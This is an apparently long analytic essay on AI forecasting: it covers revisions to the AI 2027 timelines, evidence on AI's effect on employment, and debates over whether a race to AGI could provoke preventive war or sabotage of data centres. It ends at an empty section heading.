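| November 2020 | "Point of no return" | 2030 | No record |
| 2021 | AGI (Kokotajlo), transformative AI (Lifland) | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | AGI | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | AGI | 2027 | 2038 |
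| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
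| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | Not given |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | During 2027 | During 2027 |

The first two dates are rough guesses, because at the time Kokotajlo gave only the chance of human-level AI by 2040. The milestones also changed. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* describes a Superhuman AI Researcher as an AI that can do the best human researcher's job faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. The current definition depends on which of two research teams a company would choose. Comparisons are safest between rows with the same milestone.

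In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast of when AI might destroy humanity. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted the scenario's 2027 with a "new horizon" of 2034 for superintelligence. The reports compared a most likely year with a median, and they took their new dates from the default setting of the group's website, which used Lifland's estimates rather than Kokotajlo's. Both men's medians for AGI had nonetheless moved later since April 2025, Kokotajlo's by more than two years and Lifland's by about four.

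By April 2026 both had moved their dates earlier by roughly a year and a half. Newer models and METR's revised tasks suggested that time horizons were doubling about every four months, rather than the 5.5 months Kokotajlo had assumed. He was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. That change removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new pace, so a good part of his revision came from a different guess about what an Automated Coder requires.

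### The uplift model

Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, so in August the group added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies programmers' output. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. The model therefore tracks the uplift minus one, and assumes that this quantity doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. The quantity must then grow from 1 to 19:

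log₂(19 / 1) × 5 ≈ 4.25 × 5 ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. With a doubling time of ten months the wait is 42 months, until early 2030.

The estimate of present uplift matters nearly as much. The true figure probably lies between the 1.04 to 1.2 suggested by METR's later trial with programmers and the average of 4 from an April survey of Anthropic's staff. The table shows what each estimate would imply if the finish line stayed at 20.

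| Uplift in August 2026 | If uplift minus one doubles every 5 months | If it doubles every 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | September 2027 | Late 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 1.2 | May 2029 | Early 2032 |
| 1.04 | Spring 2030 | Early 2034 |

The choice of threshold matters less. Raising it from 20 to 32, the figure in the group's full model, adds less than four months to the forecast in Kokotajlo's example. This low sensitivity is the method's main advantage over using time horizons, for which plausible thresholds range from weeks to more than a century.

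The group also extrapolated AI companies' revenue. Lifland and colleagues found it encouraging that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates. But Kokotajlo had guessed the important settings for all three, which makes the agreement less impressive. He hadn't worked out the results in advance, but someone who believes that automated coding is about two years away may well choose settings that give that date.

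### What changed in November

Three months later Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts again, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. They inferred from it a 1.7-fold speedup in AI progress, which they calculated was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In February, the speedup of research had been the prediction on which the scenario scored worst. A cruder calculation gives a smaller lead. The scenario assumes that about half of AI progress comes from better algorithms, so a 1.7-fold speedup overall requires algorithms to improve 2.4 times as fast, a pace OpenBrain reaches around January 2027.

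The group used several methods to estimate a date from the speedup. Extending recent progress in research taste puts the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027. Extending staff reports of uplift puts it in mid-2028. The group also ran its full model many times and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median arrival date in those runs is February 2027.

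That last method keeps only the few runs that match METR's estimate, which won't necessarily fix the model if it is wrong about how AI speeds up research. In August, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the model gave less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large. Either something very unlikely happened, METR's estimate is too high, or the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and reached no firm conclusion. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup of only 1.3, and if AI caused 80% of that, its own contribution would be about 1.23.

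Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that forecasters reacted too strongly. METR's evidence concerns AI research, but the forecasters also predict AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. Anthropic has provided little evidence on whether progress outside AI research will have to wait for data from other fields. Tadepalli also doubts Anthropic staff's reports of how much AI speeds up their work. In the model he uses, if AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of them than its best models. The median OpenAI researcher would give up only 40% of the team's staff to keep its best agents, which implies that AI makes researchers about 1.3 times as fast. But OpenAI asked its researchers to compare those agents with GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, so 1.3 understates how much AI helps compared with having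 none.

Others agreed that timelines should be shorter, and Davidson calls the case for this pretty clear. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but that many sceptics remain.

### Updating, or instability?

A sympathetic reader can see the revisions as good forecasting, because 2025 and 2026 produced a lot of evidence that a forecaster should have responded to. The group pushed its dates back in 2025, when progress was slower than it expected, and brought them forward in 2026, when progress was faster. It published its reasons each time.

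One can check whether a forecaster revises too much. If someone starts with a probability p for an event and revises it soundly, the squares of all the changes, including the final jump to 0 or 1, should add up to p × (1 − p) on average. For a starting forecast of 50%, that is 0.25. Suppose Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at 50% in January 2025, 20% a year later, and 50% again now. Those two changes contribute 0.18 (0.3² + 0.3²), and the final jump will add 0.25, for a total of 0.43. That is above average, but a single forecast can easily exceed the average by that much. A few more such swings would suggest that he overreacts to news.

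The reasons for the revisions are more worrying than their size. The largest one, in December 2025, mostly corrected the authors' own modelling. Within a year, events contradicted the corrected model on the main quantity it was built to predict. Even if the model's date returns to 2027, that wouldn't show the model is accurate, because the date would result from two large errors in opposite directions. Anyone using these forecasts should allow for another error of several years. Lifland did so in his August forecast, which gave an 80% interval of June 2027 to October 2070 for an Automated Coder.

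How much this matters depends on the decision. AI 2027's authors, replying to titotal, give the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school. A student who started a three-year degree in 2025 and wanted to know whether AGI would arrive before graduation would have seen Kokotajlo's median move from 2028 to the end of 2030 and then much closer again. The student could not practically have enrolled or dropped out with each update. But a student who asked only whether AGI before 2035 was likely enough to plan for would have got the same answer from both forecasters every time since early 2025. titotal recommends plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The authors agree, and add that such plans must also work if AGI comes soon.

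In their November forecast, Lifland and colleagues predict a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody substantially slows development on purpose. In the same post, they call for an industry-wide pause. If companies follow that advice, nobody will be able to tell at the end of 2027 whether the forecast was right.

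## Have jobs disappeared as predicted?

The *AI 2027* scenario predicted that AI would take some jobs by late 2026. This modest prediction looks about right, since American employers are hiring fewer young people for office work that AI can do. But unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, which is far from what the best-known warnings described. Todd writes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or output by now. Many people who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics were therefore right about jobs.

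### The warnings and their dates

The most cited number comes from *The Future of Employment*, in which the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated that "about 47 percent of total US employment is at risk" from computerisation. They judged whether a machine could do the tasks of some occupations, then used a statistical model to estimate the risk for 702 occupations. Business Insider's *Here's The Percentage Odds That Your Job Gets Replaced By A Robot* quotes their time frame, "perhaps a decade or two", which means 2023 to 2033.

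The earlier date has passed, and American employers have added about 20 million jobs since 2013. That doesn't refute Frey and Osborne, who estimated which jobs machines could do, not how many people would lose their jobs. But *Behind the headline number*, a critique of their method, objects especially to the subjective way they decided which occupations were fully automatable.

In late 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He added that it might take ten, and both periods have now passed.

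In May 2025, Axios reported Dario Amodei's warning that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Unemployment had not reached that level by May 2026, the start of that period, which ends in May 2030. Because he said "could", low unemployment in 2030 wouldn't strictly prove him wrong.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, contrast Amodei's warning with a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and capital don't explain. Goldman Sachs is somewhere in between, estimating that generative AI could displace over 9% of American jobs (PYMNTS, *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs*, 2026).

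| Forecaster | Prediction | Due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Machines could do 47% of US jobs | 2023–2033 | Later date open; employment has grown |
| Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning does better than radiologists | 2021, perhaps 2026 | True of some image-reading tasks, not of the job |
| Amodei, 2025 | Half of entry-level office jobs go; unemployment of 10–20% | May 2026 to May 2030 | Earliest date missed; rest open |
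| Acemoglu, 2025 | Under 0.07 points a year of extra productivity growth | About 2035 | Open |

### What happened to radiologists

Hinton was right that AI would learn to read scans. Kristina Lång and colleagues tested it on mammograms in a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women. Radiologists who worked with AI found 29% more cancers than those who didn't, and had 44% less reading to do.

Yet demand for radiologists grew. In *Works in Progress* in September 2025, Deena Mousa reported that American radiology programmes had offered a record 1,208 training places that year. Average pay was $520,000, up 48% since 2015, or about 9% after inflation. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than when Hinton made his forecast.

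Mousa gives several reasons why AI has not replaced radiologists. Most of the AI tools look for only a few conditions, and they often do worse in a new hospital than they did in tests. Regulators and insurers are reluctant to let software diagnose patients alone. Reading images is also only part of the job. In one study, it took 36% of radiologists' time, and the rest went to work such as advising other doctors and supervising scans. If AI took over all the reading, a radiologist could handle about 56% more patients (1/0.64 ≈ 1.56). Hospitals would need fewer radiologists only if demand for scans grew by less than that.

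Hinton told the New York Times that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He may turn out to be right, but a medical student who took his advice in 2016 would have avoided a well-paid profession that was short of staff. Radiology is also unusually protected, because the law requires a licence, mistakes can kill patients, and the number of training places limits entry. Customer service agents have none of these protections, so radiologists' success is weak evidence that call centre jobs are safe.

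### From automated tasks to lost jobs

Employers have to adopt AI before it can affect anyone's job. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that 25.0% of American workplaces now use AI, and 28.2% expect to within six months. Current adoption is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months ago. But a firm counts as a user even if it uses AI for very little. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters had expected.

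Even where firms use AI heavily, automating tasks can raise or lower employment. Suppose that 100 designers each produce 10 designs a month, which sell for $400, and that wages are the only cost. AI then takes over half of each designer's tasks for free. Each designer now produces 20 designs a month, and competition cuts the price to $200. The effect on jobs depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. Halving the price multiplies sales by 2^ε, and each design needs half as much labour, so:

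designers needed = 100 × 2^ε × ½ = 100 × 2^(ε − 1)

If ε is 1.5, customers buy about 2,830 designs a month instead of 1,000, and the industry needs 141 designers. If ε is 0.5, customers buy about 1,410 designs, and the industry needs only 71 designers.

In this example, employment rises whenever the elasticity ε is above 1. The threshold is higher when wages are only part of the cost. If wages are 60% of the cost, automating half of the work cuts the price by 30%, but sales must still double to keep 100 designers busy, which requires an elasticity of about 1.9.

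The tasks that AI can't do become the bottleneck. With an elasticity of 1.5, automating 90% of the tasks would raise employment to 316, because designs would be so cheap that people would buy many more of them, and each would still need a person. Automating the last 10% would then reduce employment to zero. Employment growth in a partly automated job therefore doesn't guarantee that the job will survive.

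Automation can add jobs in an industry until demand for its product is largely met. The economist James Bessen found that machines took over about 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, while the number of weavers grew. Cloth had been expensive, and people bought far more of it as the price fell. Once they had plenty of clothes, further automation cut jobs.

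### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence of an effect comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at American firms that use the payroll company ADP. It divides occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among more experienced workers.

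Employers have mostly reduced hiring rather than laid off staff. Young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, and their rate of leaving fell at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. Employment has fallen mainly in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them, and is flat or rising in those where people mainly use it to help them do the tasks themselves.

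The effect on total employment is still small. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups. Even if AI caused the whole 21-point gap between the groups and nobody else filled the missing jobs, total employment would be at most 1.2% lower (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21).

AI may not have caused the whole gap. In a comparison of only the most and least exposed groups, the gap is 18 percentage points, but it shrinks to 9 when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the share of graduates in each occupation. This control may hide some of AI's effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. But graduates' jobs may also have suffered for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, and the control would be right to remove those effects.

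The sample may also exaggerate the gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the 2-point gap could be due to chance. The ADP sample has a larger share of large firms and exposed occupations than the country as a whole.

### Why Denmark and Yale found so little

Humlum and Vestergaard had data on which employers had adopted AI. In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, such as accounting, journalism and software development. They linked the answers to official records of pay, hours and employment, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT came out.

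They found no average effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out one larger than 2%. Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. In workplaces that promoted the technology, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with 8% elsewhere. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation, often to a better-paid one.

Young workers in exposed occupations also lost ground in Denmark, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the American decline, but it isn't conclusive. A firm can cut hiring before it adopts AI. According to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026), one American IT services firm told the Federal Reserve that it had paused hiring while it considered using AI instead. A firm that doesn't use AI may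 also shrink because it loses customers to one that does, and comparing the two firms would then make AI look good for employment. The Danish data also end in December 2024, before AI agents could do much office work.

The Budget Lab at Yale measures how far the mix of occupations across the American labour market has shifted since ChatGPT's release, as its researchers explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of workers in the most exposed occupations should be shrinking. The lab's October 2026 update found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

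Yale's result is compatible with Stanford's. Young people in exposed jobs were less than 6% of the ADP sample, so losing 11% of them would change the mix of occupations by about 0.6 percentage points. Ordinary changes in the economy could easily hide a shift that small.

Studies of recent graduates also appear to conflict. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a national survey and found no jump in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting those who wanted a job but weren't looking. But *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment had fallen by 5 percentage points among graduates with the most exposed degrees, and initial earnings by 13%. Part of the drop in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors, which unemployment figures don't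 measure.

### Interest rates and overhiring

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic and were starting to cut back. Either change could explain a slump in entry-level office jobs, since a firm that wants to shrink usually stops hiring first, and young people depend most on new hiring.

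Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested both explanations. Controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates left their 18-point estimate almost unchanged, because the most sensitive jobs are in fields like construction, where AI does little. However, their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how the 2022 interest rate increases affected offices. Leaving out technology firms and computer occupations also made little difference to the estimate.

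Young workers in the most exposed jobs gained about 13 percentage points on those in the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then lost about 30. Overhiring during the pandemic explains the first 13 points of that loss, which reversed the earlier gain by late 2022. But these workers kept losing ground for more than three years afterwards, which a return to normal hiring would not explain.

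Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. Firms may be less willing to hire beginners they can't train in person, and people can do many of the jobs exposed to AI from home. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI in online profiles and job advertisements, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that it accounts for little of the effect in their payroll data. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was related to whether an occupation allows remote work.

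AI is probably one of several causes. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) shows that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI because people take longer to find work, not because they lose jobs faster. But finding work has become harder for almost everyone. *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) attributes about half of the national fall in job-finding since mid-2023 to workers with little exposure to AI.

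### The latest figures

The US economy lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, explains that unemployment still fell slightly because people left the labour force, which has shrunk by 1 million in a year. Low unemployment can hide job losses because people who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed, although retirement and lower immigration also shrink the labour force. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation.

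Productivity figures show no sign of mass replacement. If firms replaced 5% of their workers with AI and produced as much as before, output per hour would rise by about 5%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour had risen 2.1% in a year, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years.

Labour's share of income fits the warnings better. According to the International Business Times, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the first year below 50% since records began in 1929. But the share has drifted down since about 1970, long before generative AI. Large profits at AI and chip companies could also lower it, even if no worker has lost a job to AI.

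### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the around 1.7 million people employers normally lay off each month.

The count of announced layoffs leaves out most of the ways AI might reduce employment. As Lichtenberg points out, it misses hiring freezes, vacancies that firms never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. The payroll data suggest that employers have adjusted mainly in these ways. In June, Goldman used its own model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries, roughly twice the average number of announced layoffs.

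Companies can also blame AI for layoffs that it didn't cause. An executive who hired too many people, or whose sales are falling, may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the firm more efficient. A firm may also cut staff to pay for data centres, even if it has no AI that can do their work. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 AI-related cuts in May 2026, about 40% of all cuts announced that month, but only 1,265 in October. A change in AI's abilities can't explain such a large drop in five months, so the figures must partly reflect a few large announcements and changes in what companies choose to say.

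AI has created jobs too. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 above trend. Those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few laid-off graphic designers can become electricians. People who lose their jobs may struggle for a long time. Goldman found that displaced workers aged 35 and over suffered most, and that finding a new job took about five weeks longer (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*).

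### Could the losses come late and suddenly?

People who expect mass unemployment can reply that stable job figures are normal at this stage. Firms first spend time and money on training and reorganisation, as Humlum and Vestergaard found in Denmark. They can then shrink without layoffs. If 2% of staff leave each month and the firm replaces nobody, it will be more than a fifth smaller after a year. Employers may also keep people until AI can do the last few tasks in their jobs, then let them all go at once.

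Recessions could make the losses more sudden. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that most of the routine jobs America lost after the mid-1980s disappeared during recessions or soon afterwards. Firms had been able to automate those jobs for years, but did so when sales fell and they had to cut costs.

Low unemployment today can't rule out Amodei's later dates, because most of the job losses could come shortly before them. For unemployment to reach 10% by May 2030, about 10 million more Americans would have to be out of work. At Goldman's estimate of 11,000 jobs lost a month, AI would add only about half a million. But by a rough calculation, if the monthly loss doubled every seven months from June 2026, the total would pass 10 million by May 2030. Unemployment would have risen by only about 0.6 percentage points by mid-2028, and about 70% of the losses would come in the final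 year. Nobody has shown that AI job losses are doubling at that pace, and the payroll gap grew by only four points in its latest eleven months.

Other data should change sooner than the unemployment rate:

| Measure | Latest reading | Sign that a wave is starting |
|---|---|---|
| Young workers in exposed jobs (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | 19% shortfall, June 2026 | Shortfall grows faster and spreads to workers over 30 |
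| Rate at which workers leave exposed jobs (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | Falling | Rises faster than in other jobs |
| Employment at workplaces that adopt AI (Humlum and Vestergaard) | Same as elsewhere, December 2024 | Falls compared with similar workplaces |
| Output per hour | Up 2.1% in a year | Grows much faster while employment falls |

Researchers update some of these figures often. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks payrolls by age and exposure to AI. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, use claims for unemployment benefits, which should reveal a rise in layoffs quickly. They have found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California, though the national payroll data don't show this. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports another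 possible sign. In August Goldman described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", but according to a memo in late October, they had spread from technology to finance, telecoms and administrative services.

A recession would make job losses from AI harder to identify, since it would also cut hiring and raise layoffs. Output growth would help to tell the two apart. In a normal recession, output falls along with employment. Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook describes a different pattern, in which AI raises unemployment while the economy keeps growing strongly (Curran, *Cook says Fed may not be able to counter AI-driven job loss*). She warned that lower interest rates, the Fed's usual remedy, might then do little except raise inflation.

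## Would a race to AGI lead to war?

Readers can check a forecast of job losses against monthly figures, but a forecast of war can look wrong for years and then come true in a day, so the reasoning behind it matters more. People who expect AI to cause war usually think it could happen in one of three ways: a government might attack a rival to stop it from getting AGI first, AI advice or automation might escalate a crisis that began over something else, or AI weapons might make attacking cheaper and more tempting. Only the first requires AGI to be near, or at least leaders to think it is.

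### When striking now beats waiting

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments fight when they know that war will destroy things both sides want, and some peaceful bargain should leave both better off. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state that is about to become much stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later, so a rival may prefer to fight before that happens.

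Suppose two rival states each hold half of something worth 100. One is about to get AGI, which would let it cut the other's share to 10. The other could destroy the project today, but would lose 15 in doing so. It would have 35 if it struck and 10 if it waited, so it strikes. Both would do better under a deal that let the project continue and kept the shares equal, but nothing could make the first state honour the deal once it had AGI.

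Real leaders wouldn't know any of these numbers. Let q be the chance that the rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, s the chance that a strike would prevent it, L the loss if the rival succeeds, and C the expected cost of striking, including retaliation. A strike is worthwhile if:

q × s × L > C

In the example, L is 40 and the chances q and s are both 1, so the left side is well above the cost of 15. If q and s are each 0.5, the left side falls to 10 and waiting is better.

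### The proposal for mutual sabotage

Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument in *Situational Awareness* implies a very large L. He wrote that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in 1991, and he wanted the United States to keep a comfortable lead. In *AI 2027*, American officials plan attacks on Chinese data centres, and Chinese leaders consider moving against Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. But neither of the scenario's endings includes a war between the two countries.

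*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that states will sabotage any rival that bids for AI dominance, and proposes using that expectation as a deterrent. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that sabotage would work because the data centres that train the best models are too large and give off too much heat to hide underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. States would agree on responses that start mild and escalate, and would make clear which activities they would not tolerate, mainly fully autonomous AI research.

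The RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues object that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or carries on until a rival sabotages it. If sabotage fails even one time in ten, carrying on offers a 10% chance of dominance at the risk of losing some data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project against sabotage would be expensive and would slow it down. They add that a state that ignored repeated warnings would reveal its hostile intentions, and that its rivals could then justifiably consider further steps. They thereby partly concede the objection, because those steps could include the war that the proposal is meant to prevent.

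### What governments did about the bomb

The closest precedent is the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States had a monopoly on them from July 1945 until the Soviet Union's first test in August 1949. Some prominent people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war before it could build its own, but President Truman did not attack. The United States had only about 9 bombs in 1946 and 50 in 1948, and the Soviet army might have overrun western Europe in response. The monopoly also brought less influence than one might expect, and it did not stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin.

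American officials also thought they had more time. In September 1949, weeks after the Soviet test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Governments could similarly misjudge how close a rival is to AGI.

Governments have attacked other countries' nuclear programmes several times since, and have decided against it at least as often:

| Target | What happened | Main risk to the attacker |
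|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | The United States did not attack | A war for western Europe |
| China, 1963–64 | The United States considered an attack | War with China, and an unknown Soviet response |
| China, 1969 | The Soviet Union considered an attack | A long land war and a few nuclear weapons |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel bombed a reactor | Small, since Iraq was already fighting Iran |
| North Korea, 1994 | The United States considered an attack, then negotiated | Bombardment of Seoul |
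| Syria, 2007 | Israel bombed a reactor | Small |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israel and then the United States bombed nuclear sites | Missile attacks, but no nuclear ones |

In these seven cases, the targets that were attacked could do relatively little to retaliate. The United States and China are more like the targets that were not attacked, because each could do serious harm in return if the other attacked its AI projects. But governments can also sabotage a project without bombing it. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war.

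Attacks don't always achieve their purpose either. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Israel's 1981 strike led Saddam Hussein to begin a secret and much more determined nuclear weapons programme. An attack on data centres could similarly lead a government to take over its country's AI companies and move the work somewhere safer.

### Would AGI defeat nuclear deterrence?

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND essay collection, Fearon argues that a race to AGI would not lead to war. North Korea has a tiny economy, but no country can safely invade it, because it could destroy some of the invader's cities with nuclear weapons. A country with AGI, a far larger economy and swarms of excellent drones would face the same problem against a nuclear-armed opponent, unless it could destroy all of the opponent's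 nuclear weapons at once or build a nearly perfect defence against them.

Both would require thousands of things to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse. An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 hidden or mobile launchers would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all, if the chances are independent (0.99¹⁰⁰). Even at 99.9% each, it would have about a 10% chance of missing at least one. The defender can also add decoys, keep its control systems off computer networks, or deliver a bomb without a missile. Fearon points out that smugglers get large amounts of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them.

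If Fearon is right, the case for a preventive strike is weaker, because a nuclear-armed state that came second would lose less: it would still be safe from conquest. The expected loss from striking is also much higher. Suppose that in the numerical example, the attacker would lose 1,000 from nuclear retaliation. A 2.5% chance of retaliation adds 25 to the original loss of 15 from striking, which cancels the whole benefit of a strike that is certain to work.

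Hendrycks and Khoja think that a state with sole control of superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Fearon replies that people can't discuss policy sensibly if AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow. He admits he has no answer to an AGI that could control the minds of generals. His argument also applies best to countries with well-protected nuclear weapons, so it doesn't offer the same reassurance about Taiwan, which has none.

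However, Karl Mueller stresses in the same collection that a government might attack because it fears a disarming strike, even if such a strike is technically impossible. Fearon thinks the more likely danger is that each side in a crisis fears the other will strike first. AGI could make those fears worse even if it never made a disarming strike possible.

### Could a government see AGI coming?

Satellites can photograph data centres but not algorithms. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025. DeepSeek had built R1 with far less computing equipment than leading American companies used. A government that counted only chips could miss such a breakthrough, or mistake a new national cloud service for a superintelligence project.

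False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is about to gain a decisive lead. Suppose also that spies would notice a real breakthrough 80% of the time, and would wrongly report one in 10% of the years without one. Only about 30% of their alarms would then be correct (0.04 / 0.135). In the earlier example, q × s × L would be 12, below the cost of 15, even if the strike were sure to work. A cautious government would wait for more evidence, but one that thought it had only days to decide might not wait.

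Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal, and that they recommend inspections to improve that information. They also expect the step from autonomous AI research to superintelligence to take months or years, while one of their critics, David Abecassis, thinks it could take days or weeks. Their proposal didn't create the problem, but if governments came to regard sabotage as legitimate self-defence, as Hendrycks and Khoja hope, they would also find it easier to act on a false alarm.

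The advantage might also be small or brief. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a lead of months into an insurmountable one. That depends on an intelligence explosion, and on the leader being able to use its new ideas quickly. Fearon doubts that it could use them quickly, because even a brilliant weapon design has to be funded and manufactured, and soldiers trained to use it. Mueller adds that China might be happy to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use. China would then have more reason to spy on American laboratories than to bomb them.

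Experts disagree about whether a slower race would be safer. Sarah Kreps argues that the danger is a long period when neither side knows what the other can do, so a faster and more open race could be more stable. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks speed makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. Openness would help on either view, but governments that expect the winner to dominate have strong reasons to keep their work secret.

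Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios for RAND and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They think a state that already has AGI is more likely to attack, in order to keep its monopoly, than a state that is falling behind. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in 1945–49, when it alone had nuclear weapons, which is evidence against even that kind of attack, though Truman had few bombs and an AGI might be much more useful. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, think the main danger is the expectation that whoever gets AGI first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They recommend that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter an adversary's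 AI weapons, so that coming second would not be a disaster.

### Language models in simulated crises

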